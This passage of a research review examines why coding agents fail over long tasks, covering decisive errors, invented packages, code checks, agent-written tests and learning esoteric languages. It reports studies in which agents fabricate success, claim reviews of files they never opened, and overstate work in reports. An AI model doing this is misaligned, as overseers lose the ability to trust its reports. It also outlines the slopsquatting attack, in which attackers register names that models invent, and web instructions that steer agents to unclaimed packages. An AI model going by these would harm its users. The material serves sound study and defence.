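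Some steps are also riskier than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a text's correctness depends on a small number of key tokens, and that this number grows more slowly than the text's length. Their evidence comes from other researchers' work on tokens, and they haven't fitted their model to data, but the idea also applies to agents. A run with ten important decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, and 90 routine steps, each with a 0.01% chance, would succeed 59% of the time. If the run grew to 1,000 steps but still had only ten important decisions, it would succeed 54% of the time. An unfamiliar language might turn some routine steps into important decisions, because the agent can no longer rely on knowing the syntax.

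A model that makes regular mistakes can still be used to complete an enormous task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They requested each move separately, showing the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

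If only two answers compete and the correct one has probability *p*, it wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues observed an error rate of roughly one in a thousand moves. At that rate, a model that answers only once per move would have practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless run, and the actual run had no errors.

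This shows that errors don't always ruin a long task, but the method needs favourable conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, which is often the hard part of software engineering. The correct answer also has to be the most likely one. If its probability is only 40%, the same voting rule reduces its chance of being chosen to 23%.

This condition is most likely to fail in unfamiliar domains. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which make every attempt fail in the same way. A model that has learned only the old name of a function will keep voting for that name. Using several different models may not help either, since all five that Churilov tested invented the same 104 packages. The missing fact has to come from a source outside the models, such as a manual,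 a package registry or a compiler.

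## Where failed agent runs go wrong

The formulas for long runs use only an error rate and a repair rate, and treat all errors alike. Researchers have read the logs of failed runs to find out what the errors are and how long an agent has to fix them.

Zhao and colleagues examined in the most detail where failed runs go wrong. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, using three harnesses. Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then read the whole log and decided every final label.

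### How early a run goes wrong

For each failed run, the annotators marked three moments. The *decisive error* is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. The *point of no return* is the step after which the agent never got back on course. The *first visible sign* is the first output, such as an error message, that shows something is wrong. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return at around step 12, and the first visible sign at around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

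In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history the program Git keeps track of.

1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`. The move failed without an error message. Because `cd` also prints nothing when it works, the agent took the silence as success. This was the decisive error.
2. At step 6, the agent tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and started on the website in the wrong folder. The annotators put the point of no return here.
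3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site without a single error message.
4. At step 23, it asked Git to add the finished files, and Git replied that the folder was not a repository.

The agent used only real commands and invented no functions or packages. Printing the current folder's name at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

"No return" is a slightly misleading name, because it means only that the agent didn't recover, even if it could have. At step 23, GPT-5 could perhaps still have moved its pages into the repository.

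The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return within each failed run was one step. The medians for the two events are about five steps apart, which overstates the typical chance of repair. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, although in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps in which to recover.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tested whether a single step decides the outcome, using 102 failed runs, most of them attempts to fix bugs in real codebases. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each run. When that step was corrected in 30 of the runs and the agent continued from there, all 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that one mistake can ruin an otherwise sound run, though the sample favours such cases because it includes only runs that failed exactly one test. About 41% of the 102 decisive errors happened while the agent was still looking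 for the right code to change.

The error is much harder to spot during the run. Zhao and colleagues took 600 of the runs, half of which had failed, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 opening stretches of different lengths, and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18% of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. A supervisor watching an agent work may do better but would face the same difficulty, since a run like GPT-5's seems to be going well for most of its length.

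### What the decisive errors were

| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Carrying on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence | Missing knowledge of the domain, tool or interface | 24.0% |
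| | Reasonable strategy, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Environment | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In the first group, which accounts for 57.9% of failures, the agent had the information it needed or could easily have got it. This group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a false premise can lead an agent to the wrong result. The agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and the system returned `sudo: not found`. This meant only that `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder inside its own home directory, where it set up and verified all the access rules.

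The agent seems to have had full permission all along, because its home directory was the administrator account's. Its second command was meant to create `/srv/shared` without `sudo` and, only if that worked, run another command with `sudo`. It produced the same `sudo: not found` message, so the first step must have succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues have no separate category for hallucination. A call to an invented function could count as missing knowledge or as a false premise, so we can't tell from their figures how many runs failed because of hallucination. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits both categories. An agent writing database queries assumed that every table had a column called `created_at`, and kept inventing similar names. These columns are hallucinations by the debugger test, since the only repair is to use a real column.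 The agent also relied on an assumption without checking it, although databases can normally list their own columns.

Evidence on 2026 models points more to limited competence. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 runs by three frontier models on 45 benchmarks. The most common failures were wrong factual answers, bugs in algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. The paper attributes them to gaps in comprehension, domain knowledge and reasoning. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) similarly identifies domain knowledge and reasoning about a program's architecture as the bottleneck on tasks that are harder than the usual difficulty measures predict.

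The two accounts are partly compatible, since a wrong answer or a bug seen at the end of a run could have started with a false premise. The Harbor analysis also looked at failures on hard tasks, including some expert-level exam questions, where missing knowledge probably matters more. Its labels are less certain, because a model assigned most of them and its labels matched people's only moderately well.

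It is also possible that newer models check more of their assumptions, so that a larger share of their remaining failures comes from a lack of ability. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on game development, hints at this. It found no dominant type of failure for Claude Opus 5, which usually looked for problems without being told to. The older Opus 4.8 sometimes found additional bugs but declined to fix them, and GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after addressing the problems it had been told about.

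### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Errors are common in successful runs too. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one. Agents encountered warning signs about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). They responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed runs. Task difficulty may explain some of this difference, since hard tasks can produce warnings that are hard to interpret.

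Successful repairs were also short, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed ones. After the point of no return, only 18% of agents gave up quickly. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Each repair can seem plausible even when the agent has misdiagnosed the fault.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of these, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's prompt but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

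An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that still relied on the false belief, so they ran into the same problem again.

These figures need some caution. Claude did all the annotation, and the only check against human labels was on when each run went wrong. Claude's choice was within one step of the human choice in 59% of the runs compared. Most of the tasks were general questions, not programming. And because the study contains no successful runs, it can't show how often agents do use such evidence. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is better for that, and it points in the same direction.

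*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that in 82 of 100 research tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 did not correct problems it was aware of.

### False reports of success

In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent fabricated success, for example by presenting made-up evidence that the task was complete. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. So the fabrication was usually a response to failure rather than its cause, though it hides the failure from whoever receives the work.

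By coincidence, Wang and colleagues also report fabrication in 26% of their runs, but they count runs in which a fabrication was the original error, such as an agent claiming to have done a lookup that it hadn't. Some agents passed a placeholder like `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, and the tool reported success.

False reports are common in everyday work as well. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some errors in their material are minor, such as a miscounted to-do list. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the work achieved.

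Most of these agents had done real work. One agent was supposed to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. The code was fine, so the tests could not have caught the mistake.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports in twelve newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model reviewed sets of files, each small enough to fit in its context window. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest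 GPT-5.6 model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

The study's rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They distinguish this behaviour from hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or facts about the world. When an agent falsely claims to have read a file, the evidence against the claim is already in its prompt, so giving the model more knowledge wouldn't prevent the false claim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they did not test this.

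Agents' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents. Its reviewers found nine final reports that the logs contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was wrong. In one of the nine contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its program produced the required output on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

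Comparing an agent's report with its log can expose many false or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of them, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. The checker had the full log, which a person reading only the final message does not see.

### Faults that later work inherits

When an agent keeps working on the same project, a mistake from one run can affect later ones. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 stages of development from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents either started each stage from the project's correct code or built on their own earlier work.

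Frontier models scored over 80% when the stages were separate, but no more than 38% when they built on their own code. The drop was especially large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on scikit-learn, from 93% to 21%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from early 2026.

The score combines two measures:

recall = required tests fixed / required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

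The score for a stage is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose a stage has ten required tests, and the agent fixes nine of them but breaks 20 tests that used to pass. Recall is 90%, precision is 10/30, or 33%, and the score is 49%. Breaking tests is easy because the average stage had 6,218 tests that had to keep passing, compared with 17 to fix.

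Over a project, agents kept adding the required features at a nearly steady rate, but precision stopped improving. They kept breaking existing code and did not repair it. Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later stages for Opus 4.6 and found that failures inherited from earlier work made up a growing share of the total. If a broken test counts against every later stage, part of the drop in scores reflects old damage, which an employer would still have to deal with.

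In one failed run, the agent had to make Dubbo, a Java framework for connecting services, skip a conversion for a certain type of input. It wrote a sensible check but put it in the function that decides whether to accept the input, instead of the one that works out its value. Dubbo then rejected the input, and three existing tests failed. This is a code error, because the functions exist and moving the check fixes the problem.

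Buggy logic was the original cause of about 57% of the failures traced, and missing parts or unnecessary changes caused the rest. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned these causes, again without a category for hallucination. The agents could run existing tests before submitting a stage, so they could probably have found much of the damage themselves.

### Unchecked assumptions and missing knowledge

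An unchecked assumption about the environment resembles a hallucination. GPT-5 acted as if it were inside a repository when it wasn't, much as a model might call a function that a library doesn't have. Running one command to print the current folder would have helped, but a manual or more training data on `cd` and Git would not, because GPT-5's training already covered how they work. A harness could run that command automatically, or require the agent to test an assumption before acting on it.

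Missing knowledge needs a different remedy, because a failed check doesn't show the agent what to write instead. An agent that has never learned a language needs training, examples or documentation, such as the syntax summary that helped GPT-5 so much in Cangjie. The remedy for the invented `created_at` column depends on whether the agent can read the list of columns. If it can, it only has to look; otherwise, somebody must supply the list.

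It is unclear which problem would dominate in an unfamiliar domain, because no study appears to have annotated agent runs step by step in a rare programming language or with a private library. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary tasks and mostly 2025 models, and nobody seems to have repeated their analysis of when decisive errors occur using the newest models.

Missing knowledge caused 24% of the failures in Zhao and colleagues' data, and it would presumably cause failures more often in an unfamiliar domain. If it caused three times as many and the number of other failures stayed the same, there would be 148 failures for every 100 on ordinary tasks, and 72 of them (49%) would come from missing knowledge. But false premises might also become more frequent, because an agent that doesn't know how a language or codebase works may assume that it works like one it knows.

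## Which checks catch invented code

An agent that never questions its own assumptions still runs into some checks, such as the error message it gets when a package doesn't exist. One argument is that such checks make hallucination harmless because the agent can replace whatever they expose. That depends on which checks the code goes through and what each can detect.

### The package registry

The first check usually comes when the agent installs a package. The installer looks up the name in a registry such as PyPI and reports an error if the name isn't there. The lookup takes seconds. It doesn't depend on the model's training, so it works as well for a rare language as for Python, provided the language has a registry.

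A registry lookup detects only missing packages. It doesn't catch an invented function inside a real package, or a real package that does something other than what the code needs. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that suggests `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`. Schipper also looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as typical examples of invented packages, and all four existed.

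### When an attacker registers the name

Somebody can also create the missing package on purpose, an attack known as *slopsquatting*. Churilov describes how it works:

1. The attacker puts programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names they invent.
2. The attacker uploads malicious packages under those names. This requires only an email address, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.
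3. Later, a model invents one of the same names while writing code for somebody else.
4. The installer finds the package and downloads it, and the attacker's code runs.

The attack removes the registry's usual protection, because the installation now succeeds and makes the name look right. Looking up the name first doesn't help either. As Spracklen told Communications of the ACM, a malicious package is on the master list as soon as somebody publishes it.

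Churilov estimates that an attacker could collect the names for only about $1,160 by surveying models on the same scale as he did. Few people seem to have done so yet. His list of the 104 names that all five models invent was accidentally public for about six months, with no detectable effect on registrations, though the comparison could have detected only a large effect. One of those names was registered, compared with 24 of the other 2,178.

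The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which researchers attacked agents, using invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

A bad name can also come from outside the model. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 web domains whose instructions for AI tools referred to names that nobody had claimed. An agent that follows such instructions is exposed to the same attack even if it doesn't hallucinate.

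A stronger defence is to let agents install only packages that a person has approved. Spracklen recommends such curated lists, combined with further training of the model. But the agent then has to wait for approval whenever it needs a package that isn't on the list.

### Imports, compilers and type checkers

After installation, a Python program fails as soon as it tries to import an invented module. An invented function usually goes unnoticed until the program reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles a rare network failure, the program may run for months before the error appears.

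A compiler for a language such as Rust or Java checks the whole program before any of it runs. It rejects calls to functions that don't exist, and calls to real functions with the wrong kinds of arguments. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured how errors changed when models could use a compiler and revise their code. Undefined references, where code uses a name that has no definition, fell by 87%, the largest drop for any type of error, ahead of syntax errors at 75%. Invented functions would normally be counted as undefined references, but so would anything a programmer forgot to define.

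According to the same paper, the benefit depends on how clear the compiler's messages are and how well the model interprets them. The number of programs written in the wrong language fell by only 44%.

Compilers also miss some invented names. Most compilers treat a database query as text, so they don't catch a made-up column such as `created_at`. They also don't catch invented settings in a configuration file or false statements in comments. Dasu and colleagues judged that 43% of the hallucinations they collected would compile and run.

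### Static analysis

Python has no compile step that checks whether functions exist, but static analysis tools can look for such errors without running the code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two widely used ones, Mypy and Pyright, on Python code from six models that are now old or small: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 8% and 40% of responses used library features that didn't exist.

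The headline result is that static analysis caught between 14% and 85% of these hallucinations. That overstates how well it worked, because a tool can flag the right program for the wrong reason. The researchers examined 200 cases from each of three benchmarks by hand and also estimated how many a better tool could ever catch:

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Best a static tool could do |
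|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 57% | 38% | 77% |
| ODEX | 19% | 4% | 71% |
| BigCodeBench | 23% | 10% | 49% |

Even an ideal tool would therefore miss between 23% and 52% of cases. Many of these depend on the data. For instance, NumPy's `random.choice` accepts a list of numbers but not a list of pairs, and the tools' type information doesn't record the difference. The figures include some ordinary code errors as well as invented code, because the paper defines hallucination broadly. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, about a third of the sampled cases arose because the task didn't specify its input or output properly.

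Finding errors also did little to make programs correct. When OpenAI's o3-mini tried to repair GPT-4's code for DS-1000 using Pyright's reports, the share of programs that ran rose from 77% to 82%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

In *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a more specialised tool. It imports each library, lists its functions, and compares every call in the generated code with that list. If a name isn't on the list, the tool substitutes the most similar one that is. They tested it on 200 Python snippets that GPT-5 wrote for five popular libraries, 161 of which contained errors. The tool flagged 141 of the faulty snippets and none of the 39 correct ones. It repaired 124 of the 161, leaving 23% uncorrected.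 Checking all 200 snippets took less than 0.2 seconds.

These were curated examples of the errors the tool was designed to find, so it would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary code. In 48 cases, the snippet only lacked an import, which isn't a hallucination by the debugger test. Most of the others were misspellings such as `read_exel`. The method is still promising for unfamiliar domains. The list comes from the installed library, so the method should work for a company's private library that no model has seen.

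Automatic repair can make matters worse, though. In one failed case, the tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task required `np.mean`. The original line would have crashed, but the repaired one calls a real function that does the wrong thing.

### Blocking inventions while the model writes

Some defences act earlier, while the model is choosing its tokens. *PackMonitor* is the most direct of these. Whenever the model writes a `pip install` command, *PackMonitor* blocks every token that can't lead to a name on PyPI's list.

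This cut the rate of invented packages from 3–8% to zero in five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Generation took 7% to 28% longer, and the models did as well as before on ordinary coding exercises. However, the test covered only `pip install` commands in chat, not requirements files or complete agent runs. A name on the list can still belong to the wrong package or to an attacker.

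Djire and colleagues compared seven less strict defences on eight open models, with one to eight billion parameters, that were asked to recommend packages in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Without any defence, 29.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. Showing the model related entries from the registry worked best, lowering the rate to 18.1%. Always choosing the likeliest token lowered it to 25.6%, as did asking the model to review its own answer. Some of the more elaborate ways of choosing tokens raised the rate.

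The effect of retrieval also varied widely by language. Averaged over the eight models, it cut the rate in Rust from 38% to 13% but raised it in JavaScript from 23% to 36%. The paper suggests that something was wrong with the retrieval for npm, JavaScript's registry. A defence that works in one language therefore needs separate testing in others.

Similar methods can restrict functions and types as well as package names. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) limited models to code with consistent types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks. Compilation errors fell by 75% on one set of exercises and 52% on another.

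Miranda-Pena and colleagues built a similar restriction for Python from libraries' documentation and tested it with three small models on three benchmarks. Hallucinations became rarer in six of the nine model-benchmark combinations, but the share of correct answers also fell in six. In one example, an unrestricted model invented a parameter for a plotting function, while the restricted model used only real parameters but still drew the wrong chart.

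These methods need control over how the model picks its tokens, which users of closed models generally don't have. They have also mostly been tried on small models, so it isn't clear how much they would help the models in today's best agents.

### Tests, and who writes them

Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They expose a call to an invented function on any line they execute, and can also expose a false belief about what a real function does. How many such beliefs they expose depends on where the expected results come from.

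An agent that writes its own tests may repeat its mistakes in them. If it wrongly believes that exempt customers pay tax, it might write a program that charges them and a test that checks for the charge, and the test would pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same misunderstanding fail together. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) adds that a model writing tests after the code has its own faulty program in the prompt, which can lead it to repeat the error in the tests.

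Tests can hide an invented function. Programmers often replace a slow or remote component with a *mock*, an imitation that returns preset answers. By default, a Python mock object accepts a call to any function name, so a test that uses one can pass even if the real component has no such function. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks.

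*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of agents' own tests. Ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built features in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go over a series of stages. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the last test run passed in about 77% of the stages that agents got right and 70% of those they got wrong.

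Testing may still have been useful, because agents could have found and fixed many errors before that last run, but a supervisor could learn almost nothing from a final pass. Covering more of the requirements helped only a little. When an agent's checks covered every stated criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests. The specification usually included what the agent had missed. In 46 of 60 sampled conflicts between an agent's tests and the hidden ones, the specification stated or implied the expected result.

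Agents' tests can also reject good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a specification alone, then ran the tests on a correct program written by people. Only 30% (GPT-5.6) to 56% (Claude Fable 5) of the test suites accepted it. On wrong programs, the suites' rejection rate ranged from 13% for Fable 5 to 84% for GLM-5.2, though the Fable 5 figure is very uncertain because it rests on seven codebases.

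An agent that trusts a bad test might break a correct program to satisfy it, but this seems to be less common than tests missing errors in the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) studied an agent that writes tests as it works. In most failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. Confusion over whether the code or the test was wrong accounted for less than 10% of failures.

### Simulation and scientific code

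Programs that control machines or describe circuits often go through a simulator before anyone uses them on real equipment. A simulator rejects components it doesn't recognise and shows what happens under the conditions someone chose to simulate. Most of the programs that a language's tools accepted in *DSL-Bench* were still wrong, so passing those tools isn't enough.

In scientific computing, the program is often a simulation, and a wrong one can produce numbers that look reasonable. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured how often this happens with finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked as agents on 17 Python tasks and could run and test their code repeatedly within a generous budget.

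One of the two harnesses accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent program had run without an error. Even so, 146 of its 501 submissions (29%) gave wrong results that neither Python nor the agents' own checks had caught.

Hamdi and colleagues then looked at all 249 wrong submissions from both harnesses. In 73% of them, the agent's tests left out important cases. In 70%, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. These categories overlap. Language models assigned the labels, and the first three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, so the percentages are approximate.

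Most of these mistakes may be ordinary code errors. But one task asked for the formulas of the Specht triangle, a specialised building block for modelling thin plates, and without tools 15 models got it right in only 4 of 75 attempts. If a model makes up such a formula, the hallucinated arithmetic is still valid Python, so no compiler or package registry can detect it. Somebody has to compare the result with a trustworthy reference.

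A separate tester might help. In a further experiment, one agent wrote the program and a second agent tested it using the task description and the compiled program, without seeing the source code. The better pairing of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts, compared with 77.1% for Opus 5 working alone. The study didn't run Fable 5.1 or Astra alone in the same harness, so part of the gain may come from using stronger models.

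Which model writes the tests probably matters too. Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing the programs without tools, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that two agents running on the same model may share some misunderstandings even if neither sees the other's work.

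### Use in production

Errors that pass every earlier check reach users. Production can expose a false assumption that nobody thought to test, such as one about a tax rule, but by then customers may have received wrong invoices. The discovery helps an agent only if somebody gives it that information.

*FeatureArc* gives some idea of what happens when agents receive no reports of failure. Each new stage built on the agent's earlier code. Errors were evidently harder to notice than to fix. After a failed stage, the agent didn't notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed, but in the 50 stages where it did, it repaired the error 34 times.

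### Where checks make hallucination harmless

Domains differ greatly in how much an automatic check can establish before anyone relies on the work:

| Domain | Strongest common automatic check | What can be wrong after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Proof checker | The formal statement may not express the intended question |
| Software in a compiled language | Compiler and tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
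| Software in Python | Running the code and tests | The same, plus invented functions on lines that never ran |
| Scientific computing | Comparison with a known solution | Cases unlike the known one |
| Circuits and industrial controllers | Simulation | Conditions that nobody simulated |
| A company's business rules | Tests written by people who know the rules | Rules that nobody wrote down |

Checks make hallucination nearly harmless in proofs, since an agent that invents a thousand false lemmas loses only time. The same is true of invented packages and functions in ordinary software, as long as no attacker has registered the package name and either a compiler checks the code or every line is run.

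Checks on names don't catch false beliefs about what code should do, so good checks make these beliefs a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 80 are invented names and 20 are false beliefs about behaviour. If a compiler leads it to fix 95% of the invented names and none of the false beliefs, 24 mistakes are left, and 20 of them are false beliefs. The finished code would contain few invented names, but that would be weak evidence that it was correct.

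Unfamiliar domains make this imbalance worse. Compiling code or checking it against an installed library gives the same result however little the model knows, so these checks should keep working in a rare language or a private codebase. But tests that the agent writes depend on its understanding of the domain, which is weakest where nobody has already written tests.

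## Learning an unfamiliar language during the task

The quality of an agent's own tests depends on how well it understands the domain, but that understanding can improve during the task. The agent can read a manual, write a small program, check the result and try again. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how well this works in languages that rarely appear in models' training data. The best agent solved almost every problem in one benchmark, while in the other the best agent's programs nearly always compiled but were usually wrong.

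### The same problems with and without tools

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked five models to solve 80 short programming problems, the easiest of which include adding two numbers and reversing a string. The models had to use five *esoteric* languages, which hardly anyone uses for real work. In one of them, Whitespace, programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a grid of characters in four directions.

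The top models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than about 11%, and every solved problem came from the easiest quarter. The prompts included documentation for the language, but the model had to reply with only the finished program. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Models scored highest when they were shown how their output differed from the expected output and could revise their program up to five times.

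*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions per problem. A solution had to pass six hidden tests. The prompt included a short reference card for the language.

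| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from prompting alone | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
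| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The agents' scores are stable. Across three sessions, no agent's result in any language varied by more than two problems. The two strongest agents also lost at most two problems when they ran in a different harness.

It is less clear how much of the improvement over prompting comes from the tools, because the two studies may not have tested the same models. Both report results for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, but the March version of Sharma and Chopra's paper gives the same prompting scores for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, so the scores may belong to the older models. The agent labelled Kimi K2.5 may also be an older model, because the study's settings list it as `kimi-k2-thinking`.

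Access to an interpreter was not enough by itself for high accuracy. In March, the *EsoLang-Bench* project page reported that early agents with interpreters were only about twice as accurate as prompting, and that the best reached 13.8% on Brainfuck. Those agents ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both the models and the set-up changed before June, and no experiment separates their effects.

These differences barely showed in scores on ordinary software tasks. The six agents' models all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are all in Python. Kimi K2.5 was within three points of Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, but 76 points behind it in the esoteric languages. So an employer can't use a good Python score to predict how well an agent will learn a new language.

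These languages are rare in the training data but not absent. Sharma and colleagues estimate that public code contains roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and one Shakespeare file for every ten million.

### Programs that write programs

Brainfuck is the clearest example of how the strongest agents succeeded. A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The language has eight one-character commands, which move left or right along the row, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read or print a character, and start or end a loop. It has no variable names or functions.

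Even addition is hard under these rules. Input arrives one character at a time, so the program has to assemble numbers from digits. A sum such as 999 + 1 doesn't fit in a cell, so the program must store each digit separately and carry from one to the next. The programmer also has to remember what each cell contains and how many steps away it is.

When Opus 4.6 reached this problem, it first wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that produces Brainfuck code. The result was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Sharma and colleagues call this technique *metaprogramming*. A few lines of Python are enough to show the idea:

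```python
class Brainfuck:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.position = "", 0

    def go_to(self, cell):
        distance = cell - self.position
        self.code += ">" * distance if distance > 0 else "<" * -distance
        self.position = cell

    def add(self, source, target):
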